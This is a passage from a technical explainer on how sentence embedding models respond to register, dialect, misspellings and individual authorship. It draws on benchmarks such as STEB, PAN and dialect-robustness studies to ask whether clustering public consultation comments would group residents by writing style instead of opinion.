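| E5-large-v2 | semantic | 15.8 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | semantic | 23.1 | 24.1 | 2.7 | 51.6 |
| StyleDistance | style | 44.0 | 44.2 | 18.5 | 59.8 |
| STAR | style | 23.9 | 14.1 | 25.9 | 64.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | language model | 22.5 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 61.0 |
| Guessing | | depends on anchors | about 14 or 50 | about 3 | 50 |

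The headline scores of all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5-large-v2 are hard to interpret, because 15% could be close to chance or far below it. The second average is more informative, because eight of the nine semantic models score between 5.1% and 5.5%, which is below chance under either set-up. These models must therefore be selecting the distractor systematically, because it is closer to the anchors in meaning or at least in wording.

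Wording may account for much of it. STEB's TF-IDF baseline, which only counts words, short character sequences and parts of speech, scores about 5.6% on the same average. A paraphrase usually repeats many of the anchor's words, so a program can choose it without representing meaning. This matters for opinions because shared words can wrongly suggest agreement, as they do in the two formal comments on the high street.

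StyleDistance's lead also needs correcting because its developers had trained it on two of the 11 datasets. When Rivera Soto and colleagues excluded the overlap, its lead over the 2022 style model (listed in STEB as CISR) shrank from 12 percentage points to about 2. The order of the top models stayed the same, but the researchers warn that overlap between training and test data is common in this field.

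### Clustering and pair classification

STEB's clustering and pair-classification tests have no built-in contest between style and meaning. For clustering, a program runs k-means with as many groups as there are style labels, and V-measure scores how well the groups match the labels. V-measure combines homogeneity *h*, which is 1 when every group contains only one label, with completeness *c*, which is 1 when all the texts with a given label are in the same group:

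$$V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

A perfect match scores 1, or 100 on STEB's scale. Random groups score almost zero when there are two labels with 200 texts each, but roughly 20 on a dataset with 38 kinds of web page and 25 texts of each, because small groups match some labels by chance. Random groups of equal size would average about 3 across the 53 datasets, judging by the datasets' sizes.

Against that baseline, all-mpnet-base-v2 at 8.5 and E5-large-v2 at 11.1 recover a little of the labelled structure. Even STAR, a style model trained to recognise authors, recovers only a modest part, at 25.9. More than half of the datasets test whether a model can separate human writing from the output of various language models, which the council officer may not care about. Others have labels that mix style with meaning. Spam differs from ordinary messages in what it offers as well as how it is written, and hate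 speech differs from other posts in content. A semantic model can score above chance on these datasets through meaning alone.

All-to-all pair classification compares every text in a dataset with every other. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same label has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different labels. Guessing scores 50 on STEB's scale. The semantic models all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5-large-v2 score just over 60, slightly above StyleDistance, and the best style model scores 64.6. The 24 datasets again include labels that correlate with content, such as genre and the writer's age, so the semantic models' scores overstate their sensitivity to style.

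### Whether semantic models "fail" at style

Seven of the nine style models have a higher overall score than every semantic model, so those seven are the better choice for sorting texts by style. The overall scores mostly support Rivera Soto and colleagues' conclusion that semantic embeddings "consistently fail in stylistic tasks". But the semantic models don't fall behind on every task. Most of them score about as well as StyleDistance on all-to-all pair classification, and they do far better than chance on probing.

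A low style score also does not show that an embedding is free of style. A model that encodes no style and one that encodes a moderate amount would both choose the paraphrase on the distractor items and get the same low score. The clustering scores have a similar limit, because differences in subject can hide differences in style.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B chooses the distractor much less often than the other semantic models, even though its near-chance scores on clustering and pair classification might suggest that style has little effect on it. This is puzzling because the model ranks near the top of the main benchmark for semantic embeddings, so it should prefer paraphrases at least as strongly as the older models do. As with probing, its scores resemble those of the Qwen language models without embedding training.

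The benchmark may have run Qwen3-Embedding-8B with the wrong settings, which could explain the result. Models of this kind often need an instruction before the text and a vector taken from the right token. The STEB paper describes the pooling for its plain language models, but gives neither the prompt nor the pooling for this one. If either was wrong, the vectors may have represented meaning poorly, which would have reduced a paraphrase's advantage. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when used as intended.

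The low distractor scores of the other eight models suggest that when two texts make the same point and a third is about something else, a difference in style will seldom outweigh the difference in meaning. This is somewhat reassuring for an analyst who sorts letters by subject, such as roads, schools and refuse collection.

This is less reassuring when all the letters are about one proposal, as the invented example with a few numbers per comment shows. In that example, the shared topic had a strength of 3, stance a strength of 1 and style a strength of *s*. If the anchor is the informal comment in favour, its similarity to the formal comment in favour is (10 − *s*²)/(10 + *s*²). An informal comment on an unrelated proposal would have its own topic of strength 3 and its own stance of strength 1, both at right angles to the originals. Its similarity to the anchor would be *s*²/(10 + *s*²),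 because the two share only their style.

The unrelated comment is closer to the anchor than the formal comment in favour only when *s* is above about 2.24. But comments on the same proposal already group by register when *s* is above 1. At *s* = 2, the formal comment in favour has a similarity of 0.43 to the anchor and the unrelated informal one has 0.29, so the model gets a style score of zero. The informal comment against the closure has a similarity of 0.86 to the same anchor, so the officer's groups would still follow register.

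## Dialect and non-standard spelling

Most people can change register to suit the occasion, but their dialect depends on where and with whom they grew up. If an embedding model places comments in different dialects far apart, grouping those comments may separate communities instead of opinions. The council officer could then wrongly report that residents of one neighbourhood hold different opinions, based only on how they write. Misspellings and second-language errors carry a similar risk because they are also more common among some residents than others.

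The officer can test for this with matched texts. The officer takes a comment in standard English, rewrites it in dialect without changing the meaning, embeds both versions and computes their cosine similarity, then averages the results over many comments. An average of 0.95 means little by itself because models differ in how widely they spread texts out, so the officer also needs controls. Pairs of unrelated comments show how low the similarity can go. Comparing a comment with a copy containing typing errors shows how much the model reacts to changes of form in general. Comparing it with a copy with one word changed to reverse the stance shows how much the model reacts to a change of opinion, which matters most for grouping opinions.

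### Producing the dialect version

*Multi-VALUE* (2022) is a collection of rules that a program can apply to rewrite text in English dialects. Its developers took the rules from the linguistics literature and had native speakers check them. One rule for African American English drops the auxiliary verb, so that "the council is closing the street" becomes "the council closing the street". Others swap individual words. *DADA* (2023), which trains a small add-on for each rule, has 331,784 training examples for word swaps and 78,157 for dropped auxiliaries. Rules keep the meaning nearly constant, and anyone can inspect them. But they leave most words unchanged, and they don't reproduce the slang, spelling and turns of phrase that often come with a dialect in real messages.

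A language model can rephrase more freely, but it may change the meaning or write a caricature. It may also be better at some parts of a dialect than others. In *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (Litschko, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 translated German dialects into standard German and handled regional spellings better than regional words. A model that writes dialect could have the same weakness.

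Texts by real speakers are the most realistic, but someone still has to write the matching version. The ParallelAAVE collection pairs about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions that annotators wrote in standard English. An annotator who also expands abbreviations and corrects punctuation changes the register as well as the dialect, and the similarity score will reflect both changes.

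### The evidence that dialect matters little

The strongest evidence comes from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which tested EmbeddingGemma, a small Google embedding model with 300 million parameters. Yang used 429 standard American English sentences and versions of them produced with Multi-VALUE in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The controls were the same sentences with random changes to characters or capitalization, and translations into French, Chinese, Hindi, Polish, Khmer and Yoruba.

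In this model's embeddings, each of the five dialects, including Singaporean English, had an average similarity above 0.98 to the standard version. The controls, which included copies with a few wrong letters, ranged from 0.659 to 0.978. The differences between dialects and controls were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41, so a dialect rewrite lowered similarity by less than 4% of the gap between an identical text and an unrelated one.

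Yang also tested whether the model gives higher similarities to more predictable text. If it did, changes that are less predictable to language models should lower the similarity. Instead, less predictable changes correlated with higher similarity (+0.54), so predictability does not explain the result.

Yang averaged the token vectors in nine larger language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In their final layers, the dialect versions were closer to the standard text than 10 of the 11 kinds of control were. These models were not trained to produce embeddings, but the result makes it less likely that the main finding is specific to EmbeddingGemma.

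### What the high similarities leave open

The result was weaker for real tweets, where Yang compared ParallelAAVE's standard versions with the originals and with the same kinds of control.

| Text compared with the standard version | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Copy with 5% of characters replaced | 0.956 |
| Copy with random characters inserted (5% rate) | 0.951 |
| Original tweet in African American English | 0.92 |
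| Translations into six languages | 0.534–0.872 |
| Copy with 15% of characters deleted | 0.840 |
| Copies with random or alternating capitals | 0.702–0.786 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 |

The tweets are at least four times as far from a similarity of 1 as the rule-based rewrites were, and two kinds of typing error now lower similarity less than dialect does. Part of the drop may come from the annotators' other edits, or from tweets being more sensitive to any change, since the best control also fell, from 0.978 to 0.956. Even so, the tweets' 0.92 is probably a better guide to real comments than the rewrites' 0.98.

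The capitals change no words, yet they shift the score between a third and a half of the way from that of an identical text to that of an unrelated one. So form can move this model's vectors a long way, and the high scores for Multi-VALUE's rewrites partly reflect how little those rewrites change.

A bigger limitation for the officer is that the test compares dialect with noise, translation and unrelated text, but not with a small change in meaning, such as disagreement. A single word can separate support from opposition, so a model could easily give two opposing comments a similarity above 0.92. Dialect would then affect the score more than stance does, even though both similarities look high.

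Yang's other experiments show that similar vectors don't guarantee similar results. On a set of reasoning problems, rewriting the question in African American English changed the language models' final-layer vectors less than the noise and translation controls did. But it lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 for the controls. Using those models' internal vectors, a linear classifier could also tell the two dialects apart with at least 99% accuracy, although the vectors were close together.

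For grouping, it is more useful to check whether a comment keeps the same neighbours. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) compares embedding models by their nearest neighbours for the same sentence, partly because clustering and search use neighbours directly. The officer could adapt this to dialect by finding the ten comments closest to the standard version of a comment and the ten closest to its dialect version, then counting how many appear on both lists. If only four do, dialect may still affect the grouping, even with an average similarity of 0.98.

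### How misspellings change the closest match

Misspelling can affect average similarity and the closest match differently. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, tested LASER, an older multilingual sentence encoder. They added errors to 1,012 edited English sentences and checked whether the original was still the closest match for each damaged sentence. The candidates included near-copies of the originals in which a program had changed a number, a name or a causal relation, which made the pool about 44 times larger. Cosine distance in the table is 1 minus cosine similarity.

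| Change to the sentence | Average cosine distance | Wrong matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions added or expanded | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Slang words | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Common misspellings | 0.04 | 7.9 |
| Confused homophones ("their" for "there") | 0.05 | 10.1 |
| Random mixture of all the changes | 0.05 | 13.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.07 | 19.6 |
| Social-media abbreviations (the hardest of three sets) | 0.08 | 15.8 |
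| Spaces added or removed | 0.09 | 22.8 |
| Digits for letters ("loV3") | 0.22 | 68.6 |

Sentences with keyboard typos still had an average similarity of 0.93 to their originals, but almost one in five were more similar to a different sentence. The abbreviations moved sentences slightly further from their originals but caused fewer wrong matches, so average distance is only a rough guide to whether an altered sentence still matches its original best.

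The near-copies make this a hard test, but comments on a single proposal can also differ by only a word or two. Error rates were much lower without near-copies. When Nishimwe and colleagues tested real posts that people had rewritten in standard spelling, LASER mismatched 0.1% of the tweets and 4.1% of the Reddit sentences. The Reddit sentences had an average distance of 0.09, more than the keyboard typos, so most of the difference in error rates must come from the candidates available.

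In another way, the test is too easy, because all the candidates are in standard spelling. If misspelling shifts every text in the same direction, the shift affects a misspelt text's similarity to the true match and to the other candidates about equally. In a real consultation, some of the other comments are also badly spelt and have the same shift. The test can therefore detect whether errors have obscured the meaning, but not whether the model groups texts by spelling.

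Much of the damage seems to begin when the model splits the text into tokens. A typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, and the three worst changes in the table all do this. Some dialect spellings have the same effect. In Yang's example, "building" can be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three.

Training a model on damaged text can greatly reduce the problem. Nishimwe and colleagues trained a new model, RoLASER, to give both the clean and the damaged version of a sentence the vector that LASER gives the clean one. Wrong matches fell from 13.2% to 1.2% on the mixture of changes, and from 19.6% to 7.1% on keyboard typos. Newer semantic models may therefore do better than LASER if their training data included enough messy text, but the officer would need to test the model in use.

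### Dialects with no standard spelling

When a dialect has no agreed spelling, its words can differ both from the standard language and from one writer to another. Munich is "München" in standard German, but Bavarian writers may write "Minga", "Minchn" or "Münch'n". Litschko and colleagues built a search test from Wikipedia, with queries in standard German and articles in seven regional languages and dialects. They scored the top ten results with nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

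On queries with known spelling variants, a keyword search scored 0.390 when only articles with the usual dialect form counted as relevant, and 0.353 when articles with other spellings also counted. The score of ColBERT, a neural search model, fell less, from 0.428 to 0.411. Translating the articles into standard German raised the average scores by 0.15 to 0.29, far more than the English rewrites would suggest.

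This evidence is indirect, though, because ColBERT compares separate vectors for each token instead of one vector per text. The relevance labels also depend on exact matches with the query or its listed variants, so spelling matters more than it would if people had judged relevance. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) likewise finds that adding dialect spellings to a query improves keyword search in all five dialects tested, but it doesn't test embeddings. Milder spelling differences seem to do less harm. Litschko and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which neural search models favoured American over British spelling but still performed well on both.

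### Do texts in the same dialect end up close together?

Matched pairs show how far dialect moves a single text's embedding, but not whether texts in the same dialect move in the same direction, which they would have to do to form a group. The dialect score in STEB, the style benchmark, is relevant to that question. It combines ParallelAAVE's tweets with two other datasets. In one, a language model rewrote questions from 12 benchmarks into five dialects, guided by examples from native speakers. The other contains example sentences from a linguistic atlas, in 53 varieties of English including Hong Kong English and Bahamian Creole.

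| Representation | STEB dialect score |
|---|---|
| StyleDistance (style model) | 56.9 |
| STAR (style model) | 49.4 |
| RoBERTa-base (language model) | 40.2 |
| Function-word counts | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (semantic model) | 27.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (semantic model) | 23.3 |
| E5-large-v2 (semantic model) | 22.2 |

All nine semantic models score between 22.2 and 27.1, no better than a simple count of function words. This fits Yang's result, because a model that barely reacts to dialect should be bad at sorting texts by it.

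But the scores are strangely low. Each one averages accuracy on an ordering task, AUROC for pair classification and V-measure for clustering. Guessing should score about 50 on the first two and at least zero on clustering, for an average of 30 or more. Most likely, one of the tests penalises sensitivity to meaning. Ordering items with distractors do this, although Rivera Soto and colleagues say this score uses the ordering task without distractors. As in STEB's other tests, differences in subject may also hide differences in style.

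Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *IDIOLEX*. They took an E5 model without further training, averaged its vectors for each dialect in labelled texts, and assigned new texts to the nearest average. This resembles k-means, except that the labels determine the centres. The Arabic data contain the same sentences in the dialects of 25 cities and in Modern Standard Arabic, so subject matter can't reveal the dialect. The method was right 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. This is a poor dialect detector, but it shows that dialect consistently affects E5's distances when meaning is held constant.

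The Spanish result is weaker than E5's F1 score of 0.74 suggests. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the method finds.) Each text is labelled Argentina, Spain or both, and a program that always answered "both" would score about 0.67 if the two labels were equally common. Texts from Argentina may also mention Argentine people and places, which a semantic model would pick up as meaning rather than dialect.

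Kantharuban and colleagues' own model, IDIOLEX, learns dialect and personal style from Reddit comments in regional communities. Each pair of sentences gets a closeness score *r*: 3 if they come from the same comment, 2 for the same author, 1 for the same regional community and 0 for different communities. For an anchor sentence *a* and two others, *i* and *j*, the main loss is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda-(r_{ai}-r_{aj})(s_{ai}-s_{aj})\bigr)$$

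where *s* is cosine similarity and λ rises from 0 to 0.5 during training. If *i* is by the anchor's author and *j* is from another region, the difference in *r* is 2. With λ at 0.5, the loss then reaches zero only when *i* is closer to the anchor than *j* by at least 0.25. A second stage of training adds dialect features, such as grammatical constructions, that a language model has marked in the sentences. With a trained classifier on top, IDIOLEX reached F1 scores of 0.85 for Spanish and 0.43 for Arabic, where E5 had only 0.15.

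For random pairs of Reddit sentences, the similarity scores from IDIOLEX and a multilingual E5 model correlated at only 0.09 in Spanish and 0.19 in Arabic, so two sentences in a similar style were only slightly more likely to be close in E5. The correlation is low partly because Kantharuban and colleagues built IDIOLEX to play down meaning, and because the pairs cover many subjects.

### Second-language English

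The evidence on second-language English is less direct. *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) found that computational methods can easily distinguish native English from the English of advanced learners, and that learners' English is closer to translated text than to native writing. An embedding model could pick up this consistent pattern, but the study did not test whether sentence embeddings do so.

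*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) uses embeddings to test whether papers written with the help of generative AI have moved closer to American ones. It measures the cosine similarity between abstracts from non-English-speaking countries and abstracts from the United States. According to the paper, this similarity reflects both language use and content. If researchers in two countries study different problems, their abstracts will differ even when the English is equally fluent.

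STEB includes about 2,500 exam answers by learners with 16 native languages, which would be a useful test. But Rivera Soto and colleagues report the result only as an average with datasets on age, gender, education and other traits, so we can't tell how well the semantic models separate the learners.

The officer can run a small matched test instead. A fluent speaker corrects the English in a few dozen comments without changing their meaning, and the officer compares the originals with the corrected versions, using the same controls as for dialect. The speaker should leave out any comment whose meaning is unclear, because a low similarity could then result from a wrong guess at what the resident meant.

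## Recognising the individual author

Residents share a dialect with their neighbours, but each also has personal habits, such as opening every comment with "Frankly" or never using commas. If embeddings reflect those habits, comments by the same person will tend to lie close together. This helps identify the author of an anonymous letter, but it's a problem for the council officer, because twenty comments from one resident could look like agreement among twenty people.

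### Searching for an author and comparing two texts

In authorship retrieval, a program takes texts by one writer (the query) and ranks a pool of candidate authors by how similar their texts' embeddings are to the query's. The usual score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For *Q* queries, where the right author comes in position *r*ᵢ for query *i*, it is

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

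If the officer searches for three residents and they rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. The top positions count most, since moving from second to first adds 0.5 to a search's score, while moving from tenth to ninth adds only 0.01.

Authorship verification means estimating whether the same person wrote two texts. With embeddings, the estimate is the cosine similarity between the two texts. STEB scores this task by AUROC, as it does its other pair-classification tests. AUROC is the share of comparisons in which a same-author pair has a higher similarity than a different-author pair. Suppose two same-author pairs have similarities of 0.90 and 0.70, and two different-author pairs have 0.80 and 0.60. The same-author pair has the higher similarity in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

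The table gives STEB's scores for both tasks, multiplied by 100. The three verification columns come from datasets with increasing control of topic.

| Representation | Type | Retrieval (MRR) | Verification, easy (AUROC) | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | style model trained on authorship | 77.6 | 86.6 | 75.9 | 61.2 |
| CISR | style model | 45.9 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | style model | 49.6 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
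| RoBERTa-large | language model | 61.1 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 52.6 |
| E5-large-v2 | semantic model | 49.9 | 88.5 | 68.1 | 48.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | semantic model | 49.0 | 87.4 | 66.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | semantic model | 35.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 47.5 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | weighted counts | 51.0 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 51.0 |
| Function words | counts | 43.1 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 |

The embedding models all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5-large-v2 were not trained to recognise authors, but they score 49.0 and 49.9 on author retrieval. A random ranking would score about 0.7 in a pool of 1,000 candidates, the size of STEB's Amazon test. LUAR-CRUD scores 77.6. Counts of function words score 43.1, although they don't represent the subject of a text.

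### Topic as a clue to authorship

These retrieval scores reflect topic as well as style, because people often return to the same subjects. Word counts can also pick up these repeated subjects, and the TF-IDF baseline scores slightly higher than both semantic models. StyleDistance scores almost the same as the semantic models, although its training discourages it from matching texts by meaning. Two models can therefore both score about 50 while relying on different clues.

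The same doubt once applied to models trained on authorship. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested it by masking words in LUAR's training text. In the strictest version, they masked all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which made up nearly half the text. The formal comment in favour of the street closure would become "I ___ ___ the ___ ___ to ___ on ___, as it would ___ ___ ___ ___ and ___ ___." This removes the topic and the stance but keeps the sentence structure.

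The researchers then tested the models on unmasked text from Reddit, Amazon and fan fiction. Masking usually changed the MRR only a little, and in some cases improved it. This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise authors mostly by style. It doesn't show that the model trained on unmasked text did so, since that model may have used topic, and it isn't evidence about models trained for meaning.

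### Verification within a single topic

STEB's verification sets control topic in the test data instead. They come from PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, whose documents combine passages by several writers. The task is to find where the author changes, and STEB treats neighbouring passages as same-author or different-author pairs. Easy documents cover several topics, medium ones vary only a little, and each hard document stays on one topic. (In their main text, Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the hard pairs as sharing no semantic content. Their appendix has topic overlap rising with difficulty, which agrees with the definitions in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026).)

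Topic is so useful on the easier datasets that one team in the 2024 competition assigned neighbouring paragraphs to the same author whenever they were very close in meaning, regardless of what its classifier predicted (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2024*).

The semantic models score much lower without that clue. all-mpnet-base-v2 falls from 87.4 on the easy set to 44.3 on the hard set, while CISR, the 2022 style model, falls only from 79.4 to 65.6. All nine semantic models score below 50 on the hard set, so they tend to give different-author pairs higher similarities than same-author pairs.

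How PAN builds its documents probably explains this. Zangerle and colleagues arranged paragraphs from the same Reddit thread by their similarity in both meaning and style. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, describe the hard documents as written by stylistically similar authors. A semantic model will give two paragraphs a high similarity if they make nearly the same point, even when the author changes between them. Consecutive paragraphs by one author may get a lower similarity because the second moves on to a new point. The 2026 data are fan fiction instead of Reddit posts, but Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, again plan to use both kinds of similarity to build the sets.

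The hard set therefore shows that differences in meaning can outweigh an author's writing habits even within one topic. But nobody selects public comments to make different residents sound alike, so those habits could matter more in a consultation.

The vectors can still contain information about the author. Sung and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect author changes from the vectors of an embedding model built for text search. It reached an F1 score of 0.73 on PAN's hard set for 2025, compared with 0.45 for a baseline that applies cosine similarity to word counts. Some of that success may not come from style. Sung and colleagues suspect that classifiers can learn to spot transition words in the 2025 data, and their score on the 2026 hard set was lower, at 0.68. *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025) reports that over 10% of the sentences in the 2025 data are exact duplicates,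 some of which occur more than 3,000 times. A one-word reply that thousands of people have typed contains almost no information about its author.

### One bus journey in three novelists' styles

Famous novelists have more distinctive habits than most Reddit users. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) tests 13 embedding models on 1,248 literary texts. The texts include 96 versions of one story about a Paris bus journey, which Stéphane Tufféry wrote in different styles, and 96 passages each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Three language models, including GPT-4o, produced the other 864 texts by rewriting every version of the bus story in the style of each novelist.

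In a two-dimensional plot of one model's embeddings, the passages from the three novelists formed clearly separate regions, but the novels also differ in subject. The rewrites, which all tell the bus story, overlapped substantially, although those in Céline's style stood slightly apart. This fits the PAN results, since most of the separation disappears once the writers share a topic. Weak imitation may explain part of the overlap. A classifier using short character sequences identified the author of 97% of the original passages it hadn't trained on, but matched only 66% of the rewrites to the intended novelist.

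The researchers also ran k-means with three groups and report an average purity of 0.66. Purity is normally the share of texts that carry the most common label in their group. The labels here are the three collections (Tufféry's stories, the passages from novels, and the rewrites), not the novelists. Because the rewrites make up 69% of the texts, purity by the usual definition cannot fall below 0.69, yet 12 of the 13 models have lower scores. The researchers must have calculated it some other way, and the figure is very weak evidence about whether texts by one author end up together.

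The study then compares differences in style features with differences in how far the embeddings lie from the centre of their collection. The highest correlation, 0.21, was for the density of named entities, such as people and places, in Yourcenar's passages. It accounts for less than 5% of the variation. A novel about the emperor Hadrian also names Roman places because of its subject. As in Icard and colleagues' earlier study, the main results use embeddings reduced to two dimensions. With the full embeddings, some correlations grew stronger and others changed sign. The researchers treat the correlations as associations between whole collections, not as estimates of how a change of style affects an embedding.

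### Some authors attract more false matches

Average scores hide large differences between authors. In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) examined which authors a search wrongly suggests. They tested a general-purpose SBERT model, three style models (LUAR, CISR and StyleDistance) and a version of all-mpnet-base-v2 they trained on authorship. The candidate authors were 9,000 bloggers, 20,000 fan-fiction writers and 111,396 Reddit users.

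For each query, they recorded which authors came in the top *k*. With random rankings, every author would appear about equally often. Their index of unfairness adds up the appearances above that expected number:

$$\text{MAUI}_k=\frac{\sum_j \max(0,\ c_j-E)}{k\,(Q-E)}$$

Here *c*ⱼ is the number of times author *j* appears in the top *k*, *E* is the expected number, and *Q* is the number of queries. The index is 0 if no author appears more than *E* times and 1 if the same *k* authors fill the top places for every query.

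SBERT was the most uneven model on all three datasets. For the top ten on Reddit, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.09 for CISR, and one user appeared 39 times as often as expected. More accurate models were not always more even. LUAR was the best at finding bloggers but the second most uneven on them, while CISR was the least accurate and the most even.

The authors most at risk were those whose embeddings lay near the centre of the collection. Some algebra shows why. For *N* author vectors **b**₁ to **b**_N, all of length 1 and with average **m**, the average similarity of author **a** to the whole collection is

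$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b_j=\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf m=\lVert\mathbf m\rVert\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf m)$$

The length of **m** is the same for everyone, so the author closest to the centre has the highest average similarity to all the others. In a consultation, that could be a resident who makes the usual points in ordinary prose. Two comments may therefore be highly similar only because one of them is typical, so a fair test for author effects needs a separate baseline for each resident.

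### When one resident sends many comments

Two comments by the same resident can be similar because of the resident's writing habits or repeated arguments. We can use the invented comments again to see how strong the habits must be to matter. The comments still have a shared topic of strength 3 and a stance of strength 1, but an author component of strength *a* replaces register. This component points in a different direction for each resident, at right angles to the rest.

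Two comments by the same resident expressing the same stance then have a similarity of 1. The similarity is 10/(10 + *a*²) for two residents who agree and 8/(10 + *a*²) for two who disagree. A change of author therefore lowers the similarity by *a*²/(10 + *a*²), and a change of stance lowers it by a further 2/(10 + *a*²). The change of author has the larger effect once *a* exceeds about 1.41.

In that situation, twenty comments from one resident may form a group of their own, especially with a method that searches for dense regions, such as BERTopic's default. With k-means, they can pull a group's centre towards that resident's way of writing. The officer could then report one person's view as widely shared.

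STEB's retrieval scores don't show how likely this is, partly because its queries often combine several texts by one author. Wang and colleagues argue that a writer's style only becomes apparent with enough text, so habits may have less effect on single comments. The officer can measure this effect by comparing comments from the consultation that share a topic and stance.

The check uses comments on one proposal, with stances labelled by hand and exact duplicates, signatures and standard greetings removed. For each resident who sent at least two comments with the same stance, the officer averages the similarities between those comments. As a baseline, the officer averages the similarities between the same comments and those of other residents with that stance. Both figures are then averaged across residents rather than pairs, so that people who comment often don't dominate the result. Twenty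 comments by one person make 190 pairs, while two make only one. The officer also compares both averages with the similarity between comments from residents with opposite stances.

| Comments on the street closure | Average cosine similarity (invented) |
|---|---|
| Same author, same stance | 0.86 |
| Different authors, same stance | 0.80 |
| Different authors, opposite stances | 0.77 |

In this example, the gap due to authorship is 0.06 and the gap due to stance is 0.03, so a prolific resident could easily distort the groups. If the figures were 0.81, 0.80 and 0.70, the risk would be small.

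With few repeat commenters, a gap could also arise by chance. To test this, the officer can shuffle the authors' names among comments with the same stance, recalculate the authorship gap, and repeat 1,000 times. If the real gap is larger than at least 990 of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A real gap could still come from subject matter rather than style, since one opponent of the closure may always write about lost trade while others write about buses or parking. To check, the officer can repeat the comparison using only comments that make the same argument. If the gap shrinks to almost nothing, the resident's comments were close together mainly because of their content. If it remains, habits of wording are the more likely cause.

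The check requires names or account numbers. In an anonymous consultation, the officer could use a model such as LUAR to guess which comments share a writer, but its mistakes would probably most affect residents whose comments are typical. If the officer knows who wrote each comment, the report on each group should give the number of residents as well as the number of comments. This matters even if the embeddings ignore style completely, because twenty comments making the same point may come from one resident.

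## How far style moves the distances between opinions

Register, dialect and personal habits can affect the similarity score of two comments. Whether they change the council officer's groups depends on the size of their effect relative to that of a difference in opinion. The formula for the score shows which quantities to compare, and experiments with matched texts give some idea of their size.

### An embedding as a sum of parts

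The earlier picture of an embedding **x** as a sum of parts has four terms in Fan and colleagues' full version:

$$\mathbf x=B_z\mathbf z+B_c\mathbf c+B_u\mathbf u+\boldsymbol\varepsilon$$

Here **z** describes the meaning the analyst wants to study, **c** describes the recorded confounders, such as a text's source or language, and **u** describes the unrecorded ones. The term **ε** is noise. Each matrix *B* converts a description into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the embedding. For the officer, **z** would contain topic and stance. Register would belong in **c** if someone had labelled every comment formal or informal, and in **u** otherwise.

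Fan and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two texts is simply their dot product. If **m** stands for the meaning part and **k** for the part due to recorded confounders, multiplying out the sums for texts 0 and 1 gives

$$\mathbf x_0\cdot\mathbf x_1=\mathbf m_0\cdot\mathbf m_1+\mathbf m_0\cdot\mathbf k_1+\mathbf k_0\cdot\mathbf m_1+\mathbf k_0\cdot\mathbf k_1+\dots$$

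The dots stand for twelve more terms that involve unrecorded confounders or noise. The officer wants only the first term, which compares the meanings of the two comments. The fourth term compares their registers. It is positive when the comments share a register and negative when they don't, so it raises the score of any two formal comments, whatever their meaning.

The two middle terms compare one comment's meaning with the other's register. They are zero if the model represents meaning and register in perpendicular directions. But if the direction for formality points slightly towards the direction for objections, a formal comment in favour will be a little closer to the objections than it should be.

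Public comments can break all of the formula's assumptions. The formula treats the parts as additive, which means that a change of register has the same effect on every comment. Sarcasm breaks this assumption, because the tone of "great idea" can reverse its stance. The formula also treats meaning and confounders as uncorrelated. This fails if one side tends to write more formally than the other, and the vectors alone then can't show whether register or stance made two comments similar.

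Finally, each part should average zero over the whole collection, which would make the average similarity of random pairs about zero. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, checked this on Reddit comments from two political forums. Random pairs averaged 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.52 with BGE-base, another semantic embedding model. A score of 0.6 would therefore be high with the first model and ordinary with the second. Comments on a single proposal have even more in common because they share a topic.

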